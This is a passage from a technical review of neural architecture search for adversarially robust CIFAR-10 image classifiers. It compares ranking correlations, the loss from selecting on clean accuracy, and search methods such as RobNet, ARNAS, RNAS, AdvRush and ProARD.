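One explanation for the 0.382 is that PGD may reduce nearly all undefended networks to almost zero accuracy, so that their order depends on a few test images. Mok and colleagues avoided using PGD on undefended networks for this reason. In *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem with the dataset by Jung and colleagues, which they consider useful for weak attacks but uninformative for strong ones. They therefore built a separate dataset of adversarially trained networks, Tiny-RobustBench. Their own method, which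 scores architectures without training them, agreed well with the undefended networks' accuracies under attack only where these had not dropped to near zero.

Wu and colleagues found the same effect in hardened networks. They grouped the architectures by how many of the cell's six edges carry nothing, took the most robust architecture from each group, and attacked each one with PGD at increasing perturbation limits.

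| Empty edges | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.46% | 48.26% | 17.74% | 0.83% |
| 1 | 79.28% | 47.98% | 17.44% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 78.42% | 47.11% | 17.39% | 0.80% |
| 3 | 74.56% | 44.42% | 15.99% | 0.79% |
| 4 | 53.20% | 31.91% | 13.93% | 1.93% |

At 8/255, accuracy falls steadily as the cell gets sparser. At 32/255, the first four architectures are within 0.06 points of each other, or six images out of 10,000, and the sparsest network ranks first instead of last. An attack strong enough to defeat almost every network can therefore erase or partly reverse a ranking that was clear under a weaker attack.

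However, low scores do not always have this effect. Wu and colleagues also tested the hardened networks on images with ordinary damage such as blur, noise and snow. At the highest severity, the networks had low accuracy on both fog and contrast changes. PGD accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.574 with accuracy on the contrast images, but 0.918 with accuracy on the foggy images.

The published coefficients allow a rough check on how much of the problem is random. Undefended PGD accuracy correlates at only 0.487 with undefended FGSM accuracy, although both are measured on the same standard-trained architectures. Undefended FGSM accuracy correlates at 0.937 with hardened PGD accuracy and 0.891 with standard clean accuracy. If the PGD ranking were the FGSM ranking plus random noise, the corresponding correlations for undefended PGD accuracy would be smaller by a factor of about 0.487, or roughly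 0.46 and 0.43. The actual correlations are lower still, at 0.382 and 0.322.

Noise of this kind would explain most but not all of the drop. The rest suggests that undefended PGD accuracy is somewhat biased towards architectures with lower clean accuracy, as in the last column of the table above. This check assumes that FGSM and PGD accuracy would agree if both were measured perfectly, which they may not.

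On present evidence, the most likely main cause of the low coefficient (0.382) is that the PGD attack was too strong, which left the undefended networks with scores close to zero. If so, the coefficient does not show that robustness before and after adversarial training are unrelated. Recalculating it with a much weaker PGD attack on the undefended networks would test this explanation. A rise to near the FGSM figure would indicate that the near-zero scores were the main cause.

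### Disagreement among the best architectures

A coefficient of 0.970 sounds close to perfect, but it allows a lot of movement in a space of this size. Rearranging the Spearman formula gives the average squared difference between the two ranks:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^2 = \frac{(1-r_S)(n^2-1)}{6}.$$

For $n$ = 6,466 architectures and a Spearman correlation of $r_S$ = 0.970, the root-mean-square difference between an architecture's two ranks is about 457. A typical architecture is therefore several hundred places higher or lower in one ranking than in the other.

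The coefficient also barely changes when the top architectures are reordered. If two rankings of all 6,466 architectures are identical except that one reverses the order of the best 1,000, so that the architecture that was 1,000th comes first, the coefficient is still 0.993. Reversing only the best 100 lowers it from 1 by less than 0.00001.

Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, works out how much a decision-maker can lose by trusting a score with a given correlation. With $K$ candidates and a Spearman coefficient of $r_S$, the worst possible loss, as a fraction of the full range of outcomes, is

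$$\min\left\{1,\; K\left(\frac{1-r_S}{4}\right)^{1/3}\right\}.$$

For 6,466 candidates and a coefficient of 0.970, the second expression is over 1,000, so the limit is 1 and the coefficient guarantees nothing. The guarantee weakens as the number of candidates grows. However, Viola's bound describes the most damaging pattern of errors that the coefficient permits and does not measure how likely that pattern is.

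Much of the agreement comes from architectures that nobody would choose. NAS-Bench-201 includes cells in which most edges are empty, and these do badly by almost any standard. The most robust architecture with four empty edges reaches only 53.2% accuracy on clean images and 31.9% under PGD. PGD accuracy also has rank correlations between 0.918 and 0.989 with accuracy on 14 of the 15 kinds of ordinary image damage, including snow, motion blur and heavy JPEG compression. A large part of the 0.970 correlation probably reflects this general difference between good and bad architectures, which any competent search would pick up.

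Wu and colleagues found that the rankings by clean and robust accuracy in their benchmark matched well among the weaker architectures but less well among the stronger ones. The clean accuracies are also bunched more tightly around one value than the robust accuracies, so small differences decide more of the clean ranking. Wu and colleagues give both findings as reasons to search on robust accuracy.

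The ten hardened architectures with the best average robust accuracy are similar. They usually have a 3 × 3 convolution on five of the six edges and a skip connection on the other. The ten best in the undefended dataset are different architectures with noticeably different operations. Their robust accuracies are also much lower. Averaged over FGSM and PGD at both limits, the best undefended architecture reaches about 30%, and the best hardened one reaches about 60%.

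Two architectures may be hundreds of places apart in the ranking even though their scores differ by only a few test images. We therefore have to compare the robust accuracies themselves to see how much robust accuracy is lost when the clean and robust rankings disagree.

### The measured selection loss

The local-search figures given earlier come from Wu and colleagues' comparison of random search, regularised evolution and local search on CIFAR-10. Regularised evolution repeatedly alters a good architecture and retires the oldest ones. Local search starts from one architecture, tries slight variations of it, and keeps moving to a better one until it finds no improvement. Each search could look up 150 architectures, about 2% of the space, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 runs.

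| Method | Score guiding the search | Clean | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | Clean accuracy | 79.6% | 69.2% | 47.8% |
| Local search | PGD accuracy, 8/255 | 79.4% | 68.9% | 48.1% |
| Regularised evolution | Clean accuracy | 79.1% | 68.8% | 47.6% |
| Regularised evolution | PGD accuracy, 8/255 | 78.9% | 68.6% | 47.8% |
| Random search | Clean accuracy | 77.9% | 67.6% | 47.0% |
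| Random search | PGD accuracy, 8/255 | 77.1% | 67.1% | 47.1% |
| Best architecture in the benchmark | | 79.4% | 69.2% | 48.2% |

With local search, the architectures found using clean accuracy are on average 0.4 points below the best architecture in the space in accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Searching on PGD accuracy still leaves a gap of 0.1 points, because the search evaluates only a small part of the space. Using clean accuracy instead therefore lowers PGD accuracy by about 0.3 points, or 30 images in a test set of 10,000. The reduction is 0.2 points with regularised evolution and 0.1 with random search.

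The choice of search method has a larger effect than the choice of accuracy measure. Local search beats random search by 0.8 points when clean accuracy guides both, and by 1.0 when PGD accuracy does. In this space, local search on clean accuracy would find a more robust network than random search on PGD accuracy.

Local search on clean accuracy found architectures with 0.2 points more clean accuracy than local search on PGD accuracy did. They were also 0.3 points more robust under PGD at the smaller limit of 3/255, where they matched the benchmark's best architecture. A direct search improves robustness to the attack used in its score, but even a change in that attack's size can remove the advantage. The type of attack mattered less here. Local search on FGSM accuracy at 8/255 gave the same averages as local search on PGD accuracy, as expected from the two scores' rank correlation of 0.998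 in hardened networks.

The "best" architecture in the table has the highest average robust accuracy. Another may do slightly better under PGD at 8/255 alone, which would make the true loss slightly larger than 0.4 points. The results are also averages, so a single search may do worse. Still, these differences are tiny compared with the 5.5-point gap between two groups' figures for the same hardened DARTS architecture.

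A more serious limitation is that the clean score seems to come from hardened networks. Wu and colleagues present the searches as a use of their own benchmark and do not mention standard-trained scores. Local search on clean accuracy averages 79.6% in the clean column, above the 79.4% of the most robust architecture, as expected if the search maximised that column. Hardened networks in this benchmark also typically score near 80%, whereas good standard-trained networks exceed 90% on CIFAR-10.

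The two-stage route uses clean accuracy after standard training, which predicts the ranking after hardening slightly less well (coefficient 0.970) than the clean accuracy of hardened networks does (0.985). The selection loss could therefore be larger than the table suggests, but it could also be smaller, because the coefficients give very little information about which architecture ranks first.

Anyone could calculate the exact selection loss without training another network, because the published results for standard-trained and hardened networks include every accuracy needed. Wu and colleagues provide a web page where a user can set the operation on each of the six edges and see the results for that architecture, but they do not report the selection loss themselves. Until someone does, 0.4 points is the best available estimate, and it applies to one small search space.

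### Training-free and differentiable searches

Wu and colleagues also tested six methods that do not look up trained accuracies. Four score each architecture from properties of the untrained network. The other two, DARTS and AdvRush, are differentiable searches. AdvRush, by Mok and colleagues, adds a robustness term to the DARTS objective. The figures below are the accuracies of the chosen architectures after adversarial training.

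| Method | Type | Clean | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNAS | Training-free | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| EigenNAS | Training-free | 76.6% | 47.1% |
| NASWOT | Training-free | 76.6% | 47.1% |
| NASI | Training-free | 66.6% | 37.9% |
| AdvRush | Differentiable | 58.7% | 33.0% |
| DARTS | Differentiable | 33.2% | 21.3% |

Three of the training-free methods, KNAS, NASWOT and EigenNAS, come within about one point of the best architecture's accuracy under PGD. They do about as well as a random search that uses the accuracies of 150 trained networks. The other method, NASI, did much worse. Including attacks in the score made little difference. Wu and colleagues computed the KNAS score on images altered by PGD, and KNAS finished only 0.1 points ahead of NASWOT, whose score was designed to predict clean accuracy. EigenNAS and NASWOT have identical results on every measure, so they probably chose the same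 architecture.

The DARTS result is weak evidence against searching on clean accuracy, because DARTS almost certainly failed to find an architecture with high clean accuracy. The architecture it chose is 26.9 points less robust than the best one, but it also reached only 33.2% clean accuracy after adversarial training, while local search on clean accuracy found architectures that reached 79.6%. Clean accuracies before and after adversarial training agree closely in this space, so a gap that large was very likely there before training too. Wu and colleagues used the first-order version of DARTS, which updates the architecture without estimating how the weights would respond. The failure is also specific to this search space, because the cell that DARTS found in its own space reached 50.45% under PGD when Mok and colleagues hardened it.

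AdvRush has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its robustness term may have helped, since it finished 11.7 points ahead of DARTS, but it was 14.8 points behind a local search that used no robustness measure. Both methods lost far more robust accuracy by failing to find a good architecture than the 0.3 points that local search lost by using the clean score.

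## Searching with adversarial training inside the loop

The searches on NAS-Bench-201 could look up each candidate's robust accuracy because Wu and colleagues had already adversarially trained every architecture in the space. In a larger space, a direct search has to produce its own scores. The most straightforward way is to give the candidates some adversarial training during the search and then measure their accuracy under attack. Fully training every candidate this way would take far too long, so the methods below share weights between candidates, shorten the training, or do both. They still need a lot of computation. *TRNAS* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls existing robust searches "extremely expensive" because they train so many networks, and proposes a search that requires no training.

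*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) divides search methods into those that sample architectures, such as Guo and colleagues' RobNet, and those that solve the search as a two-level optimisation problem, such as Ou and colleagues' ARNAS.

### RobNet

Guo and colleagues search for a cell with two inputs and four intermediate nodes, which makes 14 edges. Each edge can carry a 3 × 3 separable convolution, a skip connection, both or neither. A separable convolution filters each channel on its own before mixing the channels, so it needs fewer weights than an ordinary convolution. With four options per edge, there are $4^{14}$ cells, or about 270 million. The researchers kept the list of operations short to make adversarial training less demanding.

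The procedure on CIFAR-10 goes as follows.

1. Build a supernet with every operation switched on.
2. For each batch of training images, switch off a random selection of operations, which leaves one sub-network.
3. Attack that sub-network with seven PGD steps of 0.01 each.
4. Update the sub-network's weights to lower its loss on the altered images. Every other sub-network that uses the same operations inherits the change.
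5. When the supernet is trained, draw 1,000 sub-networks at random, copy their weights from the supernet, and adversarially train each one for three more epochs.
6. Attack each of the 1,000 with PGD on validation images and record its accuracy.

The sub-network changes with every batch, so the shared weights are trained to resist attacks on a huge number of architectures. This makes them a compromise, and no architecture gets the weights that would suit it best. The fine-tuning in step 5 partly corrects this, and robust accuracy rose sharply after only three epochs.

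Most of the 1,000 architectures had similar robust accuracy. The average was 50.3%, with a tail of weaker architectures reaching down to about 42%. Guo and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish the best 300 from the worst 300 using a list of the operations in each cell. It classified 98.7% of them correctly, but that figure is inflated because the classifier was tested on the cells it was trained on and the middle 400 were left out. Almost all its weights were positive, so adding nearly any operation anywhere made a cell more likely to be in the robust group. Robust accuracy also correlated strongly with density, the share of possible connections that a cell uses.

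Guo and colleagues sampled 100 cells at each of three sizes. In cells with few or a moderate number of convolutions, robust accuracy rose with the share of convolutions on edges between neighbouring nodes rather than on edges that jump over a node. The effect was not clear in the largest cells.

They then let every cell in the network differ from the others. With $L$ cells this makes about $(10^8)^L$ architectures, and random sampling covers almost none of them, so they added a cheap filter. For each cell $l$ they computed a matrix $G_l$ that records how strongly each input channel and each output channel are active together, averaged over all positions in the image. They measured how far an attack moves this matrix:

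$$L_l^{\mathrm{FSP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big\|G_l(x) - G_l(x')\big\|_2^2,$$

where $x'$ is the attacked version of image $x$ and $N$ is the number of images. Among 50 sampled architectures, a larger distance in the deeper cells went with a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy. The filter cut 300 sampled architectures to 68. Each of these had three epochs of fine-tuning, and the best became RobNet-free, one of the architectures compared earlier. Other groups also combine cheap and expensive evaluation. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* describes a "bi-fidelity" evolutionary search that lowers the cost of weighing clean accuracy against robustness in this way.

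The scores from step 6 are useful only for ranking. RobNet-small, RobNet-medium and RobNet-large were each the best of 50 architectures at their size, yet after full adversarial training they reached only 48.3% to 49.4% under twenty-step PGD, below the 50.3% average of the unselected sample. The scoring may have used a weaker attack or easier validation images.

### Ranking errors from shared weights

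Even the ranking is uncertain, because it comes from shared weights. Guo and colleagues assume the order is nearly right, based on earlier work on supernets, and did not retrain the 1,000 architectures to test this under adversarial training.

Studies of clean training show that the assumption is safer in some search spaces than in others. *How Does Supernet Help in Neural Architecture Search?* (2020) reports rank correlations as high as 0.7 on NAS-Bench-201 but lower ones elsewhere. Searching with shared weights still clearly beat random search where the correlation was above 0.4. However, a well-trained supernet does not guarantee a good search. In *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (2021), the supernet's accuracy correlated with the quality of the final architecture at 0.52 on NAS-Bench-201, and only weakly on the other two search spaces.

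Some of the error is systematic. *How Does Supernet Help in Neural Architecture Search?* finds that weight sharing favours big models, and that the shared-weight ranking sometimes correlates more closely with model size than with true accuracy. In those cases, the search selects architectures more for their size than for their accuracy.

There is evidence of a similar bias under adversarial training. *SOLAR* (Tareen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) modifies OATS, a method that adversarially trains one network to run at several widths. In OATS, all the widths share their convolution weights and the final layer that turns features into class scores. *SOLAR* gives each width its own final layer and leaves the rest shared. On CIFAR-10, with eight widths in one ResNet-34, this raised accuracy under seven-step PGD by up to 7.71%, and the gain was generally larger for the narrower sub-networks. Sharing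 the final layer had therefore held back the small sub-networks most, so a search that ranked the eight by their shared-weight scores would have underrated them.

The supernet's preference for large models could explain some of the correlation RobNet found between density and robustness, since a denser cell usually has more convolutions and therefore more weights. But the networks in NAS-RobBench-201, which were trained separately and share no weights, also became less robust as more edges were left empty, so the finding that sparse cells are poor is sound. It is much less useful for choosing among good cells, because going from one empty edge to none added only 0.3 points.

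### ARNAS

Ou and colleagues keep the continuous architecture parameters of DARTS, the numbers $\alpha$ that set the share of each operation on each edge, and put attacked images into both levels of the search:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big(L^{\mathrm{std}}_{\mathrm{val}}\big(\omega^*(\alpha),\alpha\big),\;\; \lambda L^{\mathrm{adv}}_{\mathrm{val}}\big(\omega^*(\alpha),\alpha\big)\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \omega^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{\omega} L^{\mathrm{adv}}_{\mathrm{train}}(\omega,\alpha).$$

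The lower level trains the supernet's weights $\omega$ on adversarial examples only. The upper level updates $\alpha$ to reduce two losses, one on clean validation images and one on attacked validation images. The attack is seven-step PGD at 8/255, and the search runs for 50 epochs on a supernet of 8 cells.

Earlier differentiable searches added the two upper losses together with a fixed weight. A step that lowers the sum may still raise one of the losses, if the other falls by more. Ou and colleagues instead recompute the weights at every step so that both losses fall whenever this is possible. Let $g$ be the gradient of the clean loss with respect to $\alpha$, and let $h$ be the gradient of the adversarial loss multiplied by $\lambda$. The rule, which comes from an older method called the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, picks the mixture of the two with the smallest length:

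$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{0\le\gamma\le1}\big\|\gamma g + (1-\gamma)h\big\|_2^2 = \max\left(\min\left(\frac{(h-g)^{\top}h}{\|g-h\|_2^2},\,1\right),\,0\right).$$

The search then moves $\alpha$ against the direction $d = \gamma^* g + (1-\gamma^*)h$. When $\gamma^*$ is strictly between 0 and 1, $d$ is perpendicular to $g - h$, so $d^{\top}g = d^{\top}h$ and a small step lowers both quantities at the same rate.

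Suppose an architecture has only two adjustable numbers, with $g = (4, 1)$ and $h = (-1, 1)$. The losses disagree about the first number and agree about the second. Then $h - g = (-5, 0)$, and

$$\gamma^* = \frac{(-5)(-1) + 0\cdot 1}{25} = 0.2, \qquad d = 0.2\,(4,1) + 0.8\,(-1,1) = (0, 1).$$

The rule changes only the number on which the two gradients don't conflict. With a step size of 0.1, both losses fall by about 0.1. Adding the gradients with equal weight would instead give $(3, 2)$, and the same step size would then lower the clean loss by about 1.4 but raise the adversarial loss by about 0.1. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, $d$ would be zero and the rule would make no change.

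A smaller $\lambda$ shifts this search towards robustness, although in a fixed sum it would make the adversarial loss matter less. When both gradients have some weight, the rule used by Ou and colleagues equalises the fall in the clean loss and the fall in $\lambda$ times the adversarial loss. They set $\lambda$ to 0.1, so the unscaled adversarial loss falls about ten times as fast as the clean loss, at least before the optimiser rescales the step.

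In an ablation that replaced the new rule with a fixed weighting, both clean and robust accuracy were lower. Clean accuracy after hardening was 85.92% with the rule and 85.04% with the fixed weighting. That difference is small given how much results vary between searches, and the comparison uses only one architecture per setting.

Like most searches of this kind, ARNAS uses one perturbation limit throughout. This may be a weakness, since on NAS-Bench-201 the advantage of searching by PGD accuracy depended on the size of the attack. Gambella and colleagues describe WsrNAS, a supernet search that uses an estimator to seek robustness over a wide range of attack strengths.

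### When the adversarial loss makes the search worse

Adding an attack to the search does not always help. To check their own method, Mok and colleagues added an adversarial loss to a DARTS search, using either FGSM or seven-step PGD. They applied it throughout the search or only in the last 10 of 60 epochs. They then adversarially trained the six resulting architectures on CIFAR-10 with their usual procedure. The table compares them with P-DARTS, whose search used no adversarial loss. Each architecture has up to 16 operations in its two types of cell.

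| Adversarial loss in the search | When used | Weights | Separable convolutions | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | All 50 epochs | 2.9 million | 2 | 83.04% | 48.76% |
| FGSM | All 60 epochs | 3.0 million | 1 | 82.82% | 48.41% |
| FGSM | Last 10 of 60 | 2.3 million | 1 | 82.78% | 46.48% |
| PGD | All 50 epochs | 2.3 million | 0 | 81.13% | 46.37% |
| PGD | All 60 epochs | 2.1 million | 0 | 81.87% | 46.22% |
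| PGD | Last 10 of 60 | 2.3 million | 1 | 82.26% | 46.81% |
| None (P-DARTS) | | 3.4 million | 9 | 85.37% | 51.32% |

All six are 2.6 to 5.1 points less robust than the clean-searched architecture, and they are less accurate on clean images. This direct search also requires more computation than the two-stage route.

The six architectures have unusual cells, with at most two separable convolutions, compared with nine in P-DARTS. They instead use pooling, skip connections, which have no weights, and dilated convolutions, which spread the points of a filter apart to cover a wider area. Separable convolutions have the most weights of any operation in the DARTS search space, so these networks are small. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks gain less from adversarial training, which probably explains much of the low robustness. It doesn't explain why a search that penalised architectures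 for being easy to attack chose these cells.

### Do the two levels conflict?

Mok and colleagues conjecture that the two levels of the optimisation conflict, which disrupts the search. As they describe the experiment, each weight update fits the supernet to clean images, while each architecture update uses the adversarial loss and so fits it to attacked images.

If they are right, a search that uses attacked images at both levels should do better. ARNAS is one such search, and RNAS-max, from *Robust Neural Architecture Search* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is another. At both levels, RNAS-max adds a penalty to the clean loss that grows with the change in the supernet's output when ten-step PGD alters the image. A faster version, RNAS-uniform, replaces the attack with random noise of the same maximum size, which cut the search from 4.3 to 0.5 GPU-days.

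The table shows what each level of these searches uses and how robust the chosen architecture was on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training. The ARNAS figure comes from Ou and colleagues' ablation with the conventional arrangement of cells, because their own arrangement would give ARNAS a separate advantage.

| Search | Weights learn from | Architecture depends on | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-DARTS | Clean images | Clean loss | 51.32% |
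| DARTS with FGSM or PGD loss | Clean images | Adversarial loss | 46.2–48.8% |
| ARNAS, conventional layout | PGD images | Clean and PGD loss | 51.82% |
| RNAS-max | Clean images and PGD penalty | Clean loss and PGD penalty | 52.65% |
| RNAS-uniform | Clean images and noise penalty | Clean loss and noise penalty | 47.52% |
| AdvRush | Clean images | Clean loss and smoothness penalty | 53.07% |

ARNAS and RNAS-max fit the conjecture, since both use PGD at both levels and avoid the collapse. But neither is far ahead of P-DARTS. ARNAS leads by 0.5 points in the conventional layout, and most of the 55.87% that Ou and colleagues report for their full method depends on the new layout. RNAS-max leads by 1.3 points. Zhu and colleagues probably did not adversarially train P-DARTS themselves, because their figures for the other networks exactly match those of Mok and colleagues. A lead this small could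 therefore come from differences in training.

Other results show that agreement between the levels is neither sufficient nor necessary for finding a robust architecture. RNAS-uniform uses the same noise penalty at both levels and still reached only 47.52%, although its network has the same number of weights as the one from RNAS-max. AdvRush applies its smoothness penalty, a stand-in for robustness, only to the architecture and trains the weights on clean images, yet it found the most robust architecture in the table. The NADAR experiments even suggest that different objectives can help, since separate objectives for the backbone and the added cells worked better than a single adversarial one.

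A narrower explanation, which fits more of this evidence, is that an adversarial loss may be a misleading score when the supernet's weights have had no adversarial training. Such a supernet has almost no resistance to PGD, so the loss doesn't show which operations would become robust with training. The easiest way to lower the loss may be to choose operations that do little to the image, such as pooling and skip connections. ARNAS and RNAS-max train the weights to resist the attack, so their scores reflect what each operation can learn. The ablation is consistent with this explanation in one respect. When the adversarial loss was on from the start, the weaker FGSM attack led to architectures about two points more robust than PGD did. The result for NADAR still doesn't fit, though its search only added cells to an existing network.

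Valentim and colleagues had a similar worry when they designed NERO-Net, an evolutionary search in which candidates get only standard training. They scored robustness with FGSM because stronger attacks tend to give undefended networks near-zero scores. They also object in principle to adversarial training inside the search, because it hides how much of the robustness comes from the architecture. This is a good reason to leave it out for a researcher who wants to understand architectures. This matters less to a user who will adversarially train the network anyway and cares about the combined robustness of architecture and training. After adversarial training, the architecture that NERO-Net found reached about 40% under AutoAttack, lower than the 46.79% of adversarially trained DARTS, although the two networks were trained differently.

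A researcher could test the conjecture directly by running the same DARTS search with clean or attacked images at each of its two levels, in all four combinations and with several random seeds, then adversarially training the resulting architectures in the same way. The published comparisons change the search space, the loss and the research group at the same time, so they can't separate these causes.

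### Training a family of robust networks

RobNet and ARNAS discard the weights from the search and adversarially train the chosen architecture from scratch. Some recent work instead keeps the weights, aiming to adversarially train one large network from which a user can take a smaller one for each device without further training.

Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025), in *ProARD*, do this with versions of ResNet and MobileNet, a family of small networks for phones. Their ResNet has five stages. Each stage can have two, three or four layers, and each layer has three possible widths and three possible expansions (the number of channels in the middle of the layer). This gives

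$$\big(9^2 + 9^3 + 9^4\big)^5 \approx 2\times10^{19}$$

sub-networks, which they call students. The largest serves as the teacher.

They first trained students drawn at random, much as RobNet does. The result was poor. Even the most accurate student was about 13 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than a ResNet-50 hardened separately. ProARD therefore introduces small students gradually:

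1. Adversarially train the largest network for 300 epochs.
2. For 120 epochs, train students that differ only in width. Each learns to match the teacher's output on clean images, both when its own input is clean and when the input is attacked.
3. For another 120 epochs, vary the depth as well.
4. For a final 120 epochs, vary width, depth and expansion together.

With this schedule, the most accurate ResNet student gained 13% in clean accuracy over random sampling, and the most robust one gained 14% in robust accuracy. For MobileNet, the gains were 10% and 5%. Guo and colleagues also used random sampling to train RobNet's supernet, which may be why its scores were so much lower before the three epochs of fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, a search would rank architectures using weights that suit almost none of them.

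To choose a student, Mousavi and colleagues measured the clean and robust accuracy of 2,000 students and trained a small neural network to predict both from a description of the architecture. An evolutionary search then used the predictions to find the best student within a limit on computation. On 300 other students, the typical error in predicted robust accuracy was about 0.7 percentage points. The predictor is accurate enough to reject weak students, but its error is larger than the 0.4 points that the clean-guided local search lost on NAS-Bench-201, so it may not identify the most robust of the best few students.

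Keeping the shared weights removes one source of ranking error. RobNet uses a shared-weight score to estimate what an architecture will achieve after separate training, whereas a ProARD user deploys the student with the shared weights, so its measured score is the robustness the user gets. Sharing therefore can't put ProARD's students in the wrong order, though it can still make every student worse, as experiments by Tareen and colleagues show.

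The selected students were competitive with networks of similar computation that Mousavi and colleagues trained individually with the same kind of teaching. The table gives accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

| Dataset | Network type | Trained individually | Selected by ProARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 52.6% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 50.5% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 26.5% | 25.9% |
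| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet | 28.7% | 27.8% |

ProARD was ahead of the individually trained networks on CIFAR-10 and behind them on CIFAR-100. Those networks were standard designs, not architectures found by searching for clean accuracy, so the comparison does not show whether searching for robustness found better architectures than searching for clean accuracy would have. A user could test this by selecting one student from ProARD's trained network on clean accuracy and another on robust accuracy, then attacking both. This would only approximate the two-stage route, because the clean accuracies would again come from adversarially trained weights.

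## Searching with a cheaper stand-in for robustness

RobNet, ARNAS and ProARD all use adversarial training during the search. Other direct searches train candidates only on clean images, or not at all, and score them on a measure meant to predict robustness after adversarial training. Clean accuracy is already such a measure and takes little compute. On NAS-Bench-201, it predicted the ranking of adversarially trained networks with a coefficient of 0.970. A new measure is therefore worth adding only if it helps to choose among architectures that already do well on clean images.

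Accuracy under PGD after standard training, the obvious candidate, predicted that ranking badly. Most of the methods below therefore use the shape of the loss around an image, a mathematical bound on the network's sensitivity, or a property of untrained weights instead. NERO-Net still measures accuracy under attack, but with the weaker FGSM attack.

### AdvRush and the curvature of the loss

Mok and colleagues designed AdvRush to favour architectures whose loss changes smoothly around each image. Hold a network's weights fixed, and let $g$ be the gradient of its loss with respect to the pixel values of a clean image $x$. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how $g$ changes as the pixel values change. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

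$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta.$$

The middle term is the slope that FGSM exploits, and the last term is the effect of curvature. Suppose the attacker may choose any $\delta$ with a Euclidean length of at most $\varepsilon$. An eigenvector of $H$ is a direction that $H$ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. The last term is largest when $\delta$ points along the eigenvector $v$ with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$. If $g$ lies along $v$ as well, a single perturbation maximises both terms:

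$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\|g\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}.$$

If two networks have the same clean loss and equally steep gradients, the one with the smaller $\lambda_{\max}$ is harder to attack.

Mok and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that links worst-case loss to $\lambda_{\max}$ in this way. The theorem assumes that

- all the networks compared have the same loss on clean images;
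- the second-order expansion is accurate for the perturbations in question;
- the gradient lies almost exactly along $v$.

The first assumption is doubtful, since DARTS is 12 points less accurate on clean images after adversarial training than after standard training. The theorem also covers only the networks along a curve that joins one architecture's standard-trained weights to its adversarially trained weights. AdvRush uses curvature to compare different architectures, and only experiments can justify that further step.

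Computing $\lambda_{\max}$ for every candidate would take far too long, so Mok and colleagues simplify the calculation in four steps.

1. They measure curvature only at the supernet's standard-trained weights.
2. They replace $\lambda_{\max}$ with the Frobenius norm of $H$, the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. If this is small, $\lambda_{\max}$ must be small too.
3. For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million. They avoid computing it by measuring how much the gradient changes when the image moves a distance $h$ in a direction $z$, since $Hz \approx \big(\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\big)/h$.
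4. An accurate estimate of the norm would average over many random directions. They use only one, $z^* = \mathrm{sign}(g)/\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|$, along which the loss tends to curve sharply.

The search then solves

$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{\mathrm{val}}\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\big) + \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz^*) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{w} L_{\mathrm{train}}(w,\alpha).$$

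This is the DARTS objective plus a penalty of strength $\gamma$ = 0.01. AdvRush trains the weights on clean images only. For the first 50 of its 60 epochs, it leaves out the penalty and searches on clean loss alone, because the loss surface of a randomly initialised supernet contains no useful information. It adds the penalty in the last ten epochs to steer the result towards smoothness.

The direction $z^*$ is the one FGSM uses. AdvRush sets $h$ to 1.5, which moves each of the 3,072 values by about 0.027. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about seven colour levels, close to the usual attack limit of eight. AdvRush therefore uses almost the same altered image as a search with an FGSM loss, but it penalises the change in the gradient rather than the loss itself. The DARTS searches with an FGSM loss found much weaker architectures. One likely reason is that AdvRush keeps the clean loss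 as its main objective, so it can't lower its score by filling the cell with pooling and skip connections.

The strength of the penalty had little effect on robust accuracy. Mok and colleagues repeated the search with $\gamma$ between 0.001 and 0.1, and accuracy under twenty-step PGD after adversarial training rose only from 52.7% to 53.7%. The two strongest settings lowered clean accuracy to about 83%, compared with 87.3% at the default. DARTS, the closest comparison to a search without the penalty, reached 50.45% under PGD. Even a very weak penalty coincided with a gain of about two points, but some of this could come from network size, since the default AdvRush network has 4.2 million weights and DARTS has 3.3 million.

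It is also unclear whether the penalty works for the reason the theory gives. Mok and colleagues report the harmonic mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM, after standard training, for the architectures found at the five penalty strengths. Three of the five scored between 63.5 and 66.3, below the 69.9 of the clean-searched P-DARTS, yet all five were more robust than P-DARTS after adversarial training. Plots of the loss around an image do look smoother for the default AdvRush architecture than for P-DARTS, both before and after adversarial training. The penalty seems to find architectures that respond well to adversarial training, but not because they are consistently harder to attack beforehand.

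### Bounds on sensitivity in RACL and DSRNA

A more direct way to weaken an attack is to limit how much a network's output can change. A function has a Lipschitz constant $\lambda$ if a change of size $\varepsilon$ in its input never changes its output by more than $\lambda\varepsilon$. If the loss has a small Lipschitz constant with respect to the image, no attack within the allowed perturbation size can raise the loss much.

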